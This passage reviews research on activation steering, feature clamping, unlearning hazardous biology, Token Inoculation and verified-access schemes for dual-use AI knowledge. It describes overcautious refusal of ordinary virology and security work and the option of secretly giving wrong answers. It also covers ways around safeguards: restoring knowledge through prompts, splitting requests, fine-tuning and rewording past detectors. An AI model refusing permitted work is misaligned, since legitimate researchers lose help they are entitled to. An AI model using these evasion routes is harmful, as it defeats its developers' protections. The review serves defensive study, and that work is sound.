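The developer usually finds the direction v by averaging the activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that don't. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Steering can move the activations any distance, whereas LEACE moves them only far enough to make the averages equal.

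In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise, taking initiative and refusing harmful requests. They steered three open-weight models towards each behaviour for which they had a working direction, and another model scored the answers for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the chosen directions.

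Most of the variation was in whether the model became more elaborate or more terse. The number of side effects also varied widely. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

Developers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two directions, assuming that nearly perpendicular directions won't interfere. Ong and colleagues found that this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The angle is the same whichever direction is used for steering, so it can't explain the cases where steering towards thoroughness made a model disclose more uncertainty but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction was no less likely than others to affect refusal. These results also weaken the case for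 using the geometry of directions alone to judge whether an edit is selective.

The study measured behaviour rather than knowledge, and the researchers kept the strength below the level at which the text broke down. Damage is easier to see above that level. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to reason from the form of an argument rather than its content. The models stayed fluent at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 but deteriorated from about 0.8. Tasks that needed factual knowledge suffered much more than formal logic. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), existing methods that steered every token made a model answer general exam questions with fragments of web addresses.

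Steering doesn't always cause such damage. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations towards or away from a direction without changing their length. Scores on a set of short general benchmarks mostly held up across the angles, but all of them dropped in one range.

The best layer depends on what the developer wants to change. Ong and colleagues steered near the middle of each model because behaviours responded reliably there. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) got the best results for facts about particular people in the first quarter of the layers. They think models encode such facts earlier than general behaviours. Toxic language needs a different direction at most layers, though Atil and colleagues found that these directions become more alike towards the end of the model.

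### Steering only when a condition is met

Steering that is always on affects harmless requests as much as harmful ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made steering depend on the request. They calculated one direction that makes a model refuse and another that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. While the model reads a request, the software compares the model's activations with the second direction and adds the refusal direction only if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold.

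With the refusal direction always on, the models refused harmful and harmless requests alike. With the condition, the shares of requests they refused changed as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the high selectivity in this test doesn't show what would happen to a question about vaccines. In a more relevant experiment, the team made a model answer only one category of request and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal opinions, which resemble them more closely. The condition therefore seems least reliable at distinguishing similar subjects, which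 is what a developer most needs it to do.

Turani and colleagues used a similar condition to make models forget facts about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Their method sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and calculates a direction for each. A separate language model with 22 million weights compares every question with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the main model runs unchanged. Otherwise, the method rotates the main model's activations away from the matching directions, after removing whatever those directions share with the retain set.

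Applying one direction to every question reduced the usefulness score of a model with 1 billion weights to zero. Applying it only to questions that met the condition kept the score within 0.01 of the untreated model's. The same was true for models with 3 and 8 billion weights.

The team also kept the condition but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, was 0.13 with the instruction and 0.68 with the rotation. So the rotation does more than make the model decline to answer, though the weights still hold the facts. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the 1-billion-weight model's behaviour on those authors from that of a model that had never learned about them, but it could when the task was to forget 5%.

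A badly placed threshold can undo the benefit of correcting only some tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that corrects a token only when its activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In a model with 70 billion weights, ordinary neutral text also fell on that side, so the method corrected it unnecessarily and the general exam score dropped by 16 points. Another method in the study stayed within about three points of the untreated model's score.

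### Switching off biology features

A steering direction can mix several concepts together. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum:

activations = f₁ · v₁ + f₂ · v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. There may be 16,000 features or more, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. This makes many of them interpretable. For example, a feature that is active only on text about antibiotics probably represents something about antibiotics. A developer can then change one f and leave the others unchanged.

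In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on hazardous biology in two models with about 2 billion weights. To make sure the models knew the answers, they used only questions that a model got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

The researchers first tested one feature on one question. Setting the feature to zero whenever it became active had no noticeable effect, so they set it to negative values instead. At −5, little changed. Between −10 and −15, the correct answer became less likely, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated exam subjects did not fall even at −30. Zeroing may fail because other features, or the error term, carry the same information, but the researchers did not establish why.

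The feature was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. A model that can't use these ordinary biological ideas is less useful to any biologist. Farrell and colleagues say only that the side effects outside biology were small. Their exam questions covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the test could not have revealed damage to the close retain set.

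They then changed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in one of the models. For the same reduction in hazardous knowledge, the method hurt performance on the unrelated exam subjects more than RMU did, but it raised the loss on general web text less. In the other model, RMU increased the share of questions answered with option A from 25% to 62%, so part of the fall in that model's score may reflect a bias toward option A rather than lost knowledge.

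The researchers also checked whether the features' directions mattered. They still intervened only when the biology features became active, but pushed a random feature to a large negative value instead. This worked much worse in one model but just as well in the other, which suggests that the biology features in the second model mainly detected the subject, and that any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

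### Conditional clamping

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made the detection explicit. They first selected about 20 features that were much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For each input they then calculated

ρ = tokens with at least one selected feature active / all tokens

If ρ is above a threshold, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, the model runs normally. The threshold was usually the 95th percentile of ρ across the retain texts.

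They tested a model with 2 billion weights on questions that it had answered correctly in every order, so its original score was 100% and guessing would give about 25%. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest hazardous score among those that kept at least 99% of the score on other subjects:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Other exam subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
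| Clamping features wherever they are active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Clamping only above the threshold | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Adding the condition reversed the earlier ranking against RMU. Without it, strong clamping of the same features still suppressed hazardous knowledge but also lowered the other scores, so the condition accounts for much of the selectivity.

The other exam subjects were again history, geography, computer science and human ageing. For hazardous cybersecurity, the researchers replaced computer science with biology. In both cases they left out the subject nearest to the one they were removing. They also tried choosing the features without a forget set, by searching published feature descriptions for the word "Biology", and even this version did better than RMU on hazardous biology. Not needing a forget set is convenient for developers, but the result strongly suggests that the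 method can work by recognising biology in general rather than hazardous biology.

Results were more encouraging in an experiment where the model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them. Its score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The researchers set the threshold for this experiment using closely related text, whereas for hazardous biology they used Wikipedia articles on all subjects.

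Muhamed and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the hazardous questions. When the intervention was on only after fine-tuning, the score rose gradually. When it was on only during fine-tuning, the score stayed near chance for about six passes through the questions, then began to recover. Using it both during and after fine-tuning delayed the recovery to about seven passes. These results assume an attacker who can fine-tune the model through the developer's service but can't remove the intervention.

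### The selectivity of the detector

An intervention that acts only on dangerous requests can be as crude as the developer likes without harming useful skills, provided the detector is accurate. The developer has to separate dangerous requests from useful ones instead of separating the underlying knowledge inside the model. Detector errors either let dangerous requests through or degrade the answers to useful ones.

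Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, and that the detector catches 95% of those but also fires on 5% of the rest. In a million requests:

dangerous requests caught = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless requests disturbed = 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

About 98% of the interventions would then affect harmless requests. A detector that responds to biological vocabulary would mostly flag biologists' requests. As with a data filter, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Muhamed and colleagues found that thresholds above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, while those below the 90th did more damage to general knowledge.

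A false alarm may also be hard for the user to notice, because the model can give a wrong answer instead of a visible refusal. When Farrell and colleagues forced their biology feature far enough down, the model chose a wrong answer almost with certainty. A vaccine researcher could not tell from such an answer that the software had intervened.

Attackers will try to avoid the detector by rewording their requests. Turani and colleagues report that their condition held up against seven families of such attacks. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found ways to disguise a model's activations, but expect these to work less well for attackers who can't see inside the model.

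Better detectors would reduce both kinds of error, but some requests don't contain the information a detector would need. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words, and the model's activations will then be the same for both.

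## What to do when the skills cannot be cleanly separated

If removing a dangerous capability would destroy too much useful knowledge, the developer can leave the capability in the model and limit who can use it. The developer may need such limits even after a successful removal, because a model can use dangerous knowledge that isn't stored in its weights.

### Knowledge from outside the weights

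A language model can learn from its prompt. If a user explains the rules of a new game, the model can often play it, although its weights haven't changed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that a prompt can restore removed knowledge in the same way. They imagine a model that has forgotten what a tiger is. It still knows the words "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two to describe a zebra. A user who defines a tiger as a big, striped cat gives the concept back:

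treated model (explanation + question) ≈ original model (question)

Even perfect removal can't prevent this, because a model that had never read about tigers could follow the same definition. The developer would have to delete "striped" too, and the model would then know less about zebras.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiments. O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea on models trained without hazardous biology. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers both provided it and fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology.

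This mainly tests reading comprehension, since each abstract contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may contribute little. That reply is convincing when the answer is a single fact in a single abstract, but less so when a model can find dozens of papers, work out which ones matter and combine them faster than a novice could.

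A model may also infer the missing knowledge from what it still knows. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a weakness of both filtering and unlearning, though there is little direct evidence of it for dangerous subjects. Judging by the chess models that had never seen a check, knowledge that follows from general principles may be easier to reconstruct than an arbitrary rule or an experimental result. Models that reason better will presumably reconstruct more, so a removal that works on one model may not work on its successor.

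Removal still makes misuse harder, because an attacker has to find the missing material and recognise that it matters. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it as one layer of protection among several. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks, including prompts that contained 16 solved example questions, better than filtering alone.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter prompts and answers, though they expect the filters to be imperfect. An attacker can divide a harmful request into several questions that each look harmless. An attacker can also learn from a refusal that a particular recipe is dangerous.

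### Access by verified need

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes judging a request by reliable information about the user as well as by its text. Anyone can claim to be a virologist in a chat, but an identity check or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake. The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and rate each one by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes.
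2. The developer chooses a check for each category. Basic biology might need none, moderately risky material might need proof of identity, and the riskiest might need a professional certificate.
3. Software classifies each answer as the model writes it.
4. If the user lacks the necessary credential, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. When the classification is doubtful, it can answer but log the exchange for review.

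The developer could apply these checks only to requests that the model would otherwise refuse, so that legitimate users could get answers. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough, but an attacker who passed a check would get answers that nobody could get before.

Requiring verification for questions that models now answer would hinder attackers who split up their requests, but it would also inconvenience everyone else who asks those questions. Wybitul estimated the inconvenience by searching the topic descriptions of a million conversations with Claude for terms such as "virus" and "immune". Even a crude system that required verification for every match would affect only 0.85% of the million conversations. For comparison, one existing safety filter wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests.

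But the burden would fall very unevenly. The 0.85% is an average over users of Claude's free and Pro plans, most of whom rarely ask about pathogens, while a virologist might need verification for almost everything. The burden on that virologist would depend on whether the check is quick and possible to pass.

Identity checks cost less than $2 per user, but professional certificates are harder to rely on because some countries don't issue them. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving some users by hand. Linking real names to sensitive questions also risks surveillance and leaks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers can use stolen identities and that verification may exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Even a genuine certificate shows only that its holder has had some training, not what they intend to do.

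### One model for different users

Classifying answers is difficult because the classifier usually has to be smaller and faster than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. A developer could instead train a separate model for each level of access, so that the public version lacks the restricted knowledge. But this could require dozens of models.

GRAM, the system of removable modules that Roland and colleagues built, could provide those versions from a single training run. With four modules that can each be on or off, there are

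2⁴ = 16 versions

Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that receives the virology module when other customers do not.

Wybitul's design lets the model activate a module when it needs one. Separate software detects the activation and checks whether the user has permission. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. The idea is attractive, but it was purely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it.

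O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge outside the model. The developer would train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to learn from a prompt, which is the same ability that weakens filtering as a defence.

Modules and databases give access to whole subjects, so a developer who gives a user the virology module still needs another safeguard against misuse.

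### Token Inoculation

Ordinary refusal training often makes a model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes a two-stage method, Token Inoculation, to make refusals more precise by also teaching the model the dangerous answers.

In the first, the model continues pretraining on 5,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. In the papers, a special marker token precedes each sentence whose hazard score is above a threshold. The score depends on whether the sentence is closer in meaning to sentences about manipulating organisms or to sentences about clinical care. About 40% of the sentences receive the marker.

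The second stage fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed before each correct answer. The training data also includes 500 of the same questions without the marker, paired with refusals, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The model learns to give the dangerous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent, and public users never receive the marker.

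The researchers compared the method with refusal training alone and with RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | Other subjects, including virology |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The hazardous score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On the other subjects, Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original score (74.2, down from 79.7). On two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model, it kept only about 78%.

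Removing a dangerous capability can damage closely related skills, as the virology results show. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the model with refusal training alone refused 97, and the model with Token Inoculation refused 33. When the models had to write out their answers, the Token Inoculation model refused 88% of hazardous questions. It also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% for the model with refusal training alone. A virologist would probably still find a 30% refusal rate frustrating.

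RMU almost never refused in the written test. It answered 91% of the hazardous questions incorrectly, and at least one of three language model judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation.

The researchers then tested whether knowing the dangerous answers makes refusal more selective. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at telling hazardous questions from ordinary ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which did not know medicine, learned to refuse medical questions more easily, but they had to refuse the whole field rather than part of it.

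Token Inoculation restricts access to dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights, and the fine-tuning even gives the model practice in producing dangerous answers. Anyone with the weights could supply the marker, so the researchers propose the method only for models that the developer hosts. Typing the marker into hazardous questions did not help users get around the restriction, and the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

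### Trusted-access schemes in 2026

Anthropic now offers the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with safeguards that limit some work in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. By default, the company keeps these users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The score is an average over many sciences, so Fable could still be much worse than Mythos at virology.

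Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels of access:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
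| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security company needs separate permission to use the models for its clients.

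Individuals have to show a government identity document. Organisations seeking Red Team access must also have background checks and certain security controls, and must provide evidence of their work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and meets some other conditions. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team access.

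Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program applies looser safeguards to approved professionals. OpenAI has several schemes besides the one for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biological work. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes another programme, Rosalind Biodefense, in which OpenAI pays for access by selected developers and government partners working on early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

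These schemes spare some of the people a blanket refusal would harm most. They also favour established institutions, which can produce the required documents more easily.

### When legitimate researchers are refused

Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. When its classifier detected one, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but considered it better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

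Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a classifier introduced in August diverted about 85% fewer biology requests than the old one in the company's tests. The improvement was mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. The system still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

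The 85% figure doesn't show how often legitimate researchers were still blocked, because Anthropic did not say how many biology requests the classifier had diverted before the change, or what share of those it still diverted were harmless. Anthropic did say that the classifier is designed to block some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but it gives no rate in its description of its special access programme.

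PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, described similar complaints in April from security researchers, who said Claude was blocking work on software vulnerabilities. If something earlier in a conversation triggered the safeguards, Claude could reject even a simple follow-up question, and the researcher had to start again. Verification doesn't completely solve this. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work they are allowed to do.

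Some proposed safeguards would be worse for researchers than an open refusal. The Frontier Model Forum lists one option of secretly slowing down suspicious users or giving them useless or wrong answers, but warns that this could seriously mislead a legitimate user. After a refusal, a scientist at least knows to look elsewhere or apply for access.

Developers also have to act without knowing a user's purpose. Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off several users whose work resembled bioweapons research. The users had evaded geographic restrictions and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic still doesn't know whether they meant any harm. Their evasions seem a reasonable basis for cutting them off, but a careful attacker with a real laboratory job might not need to evade anything.

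### Comparing the options

A developer who hosts the model can combine removal with restrictions on access, and can loosen or tighten those restrictions without training the model again. A developer who publishes the weights has only the first three options in this table:

| Option | What it spares | What it costs | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | General knowledge and much of the neighbouring knowledge | A new pretraining run for each change, and the loss of some harmless text | Everyone who needs the removed subject, including defenders |
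| Train the subject into a module | The whole subject, for approved users | Good labels and sometimes a little general performance | Users without approval |
| Edit the finished model | General knowledge, and neighbouring knowledge less reliably | Little computation, but retraining may restore the knowledge | Researchers in neighbouring fields |
| Token Inoculation | Most neighbouring knowledge | The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so the developer must host the model | Specialists whose ordinary questions it refuses |
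| Block or divert risky requests | All the model's knowledge, and most users' work | Continual work on classifiers, with errors in both directions | Biologists and security researchers without special access |
| Verify users | Professional work in the restricted subject | Reviews, data retention and the risk that an approved user is malicious | Independent researchers, small firms and people without recognised certificates |
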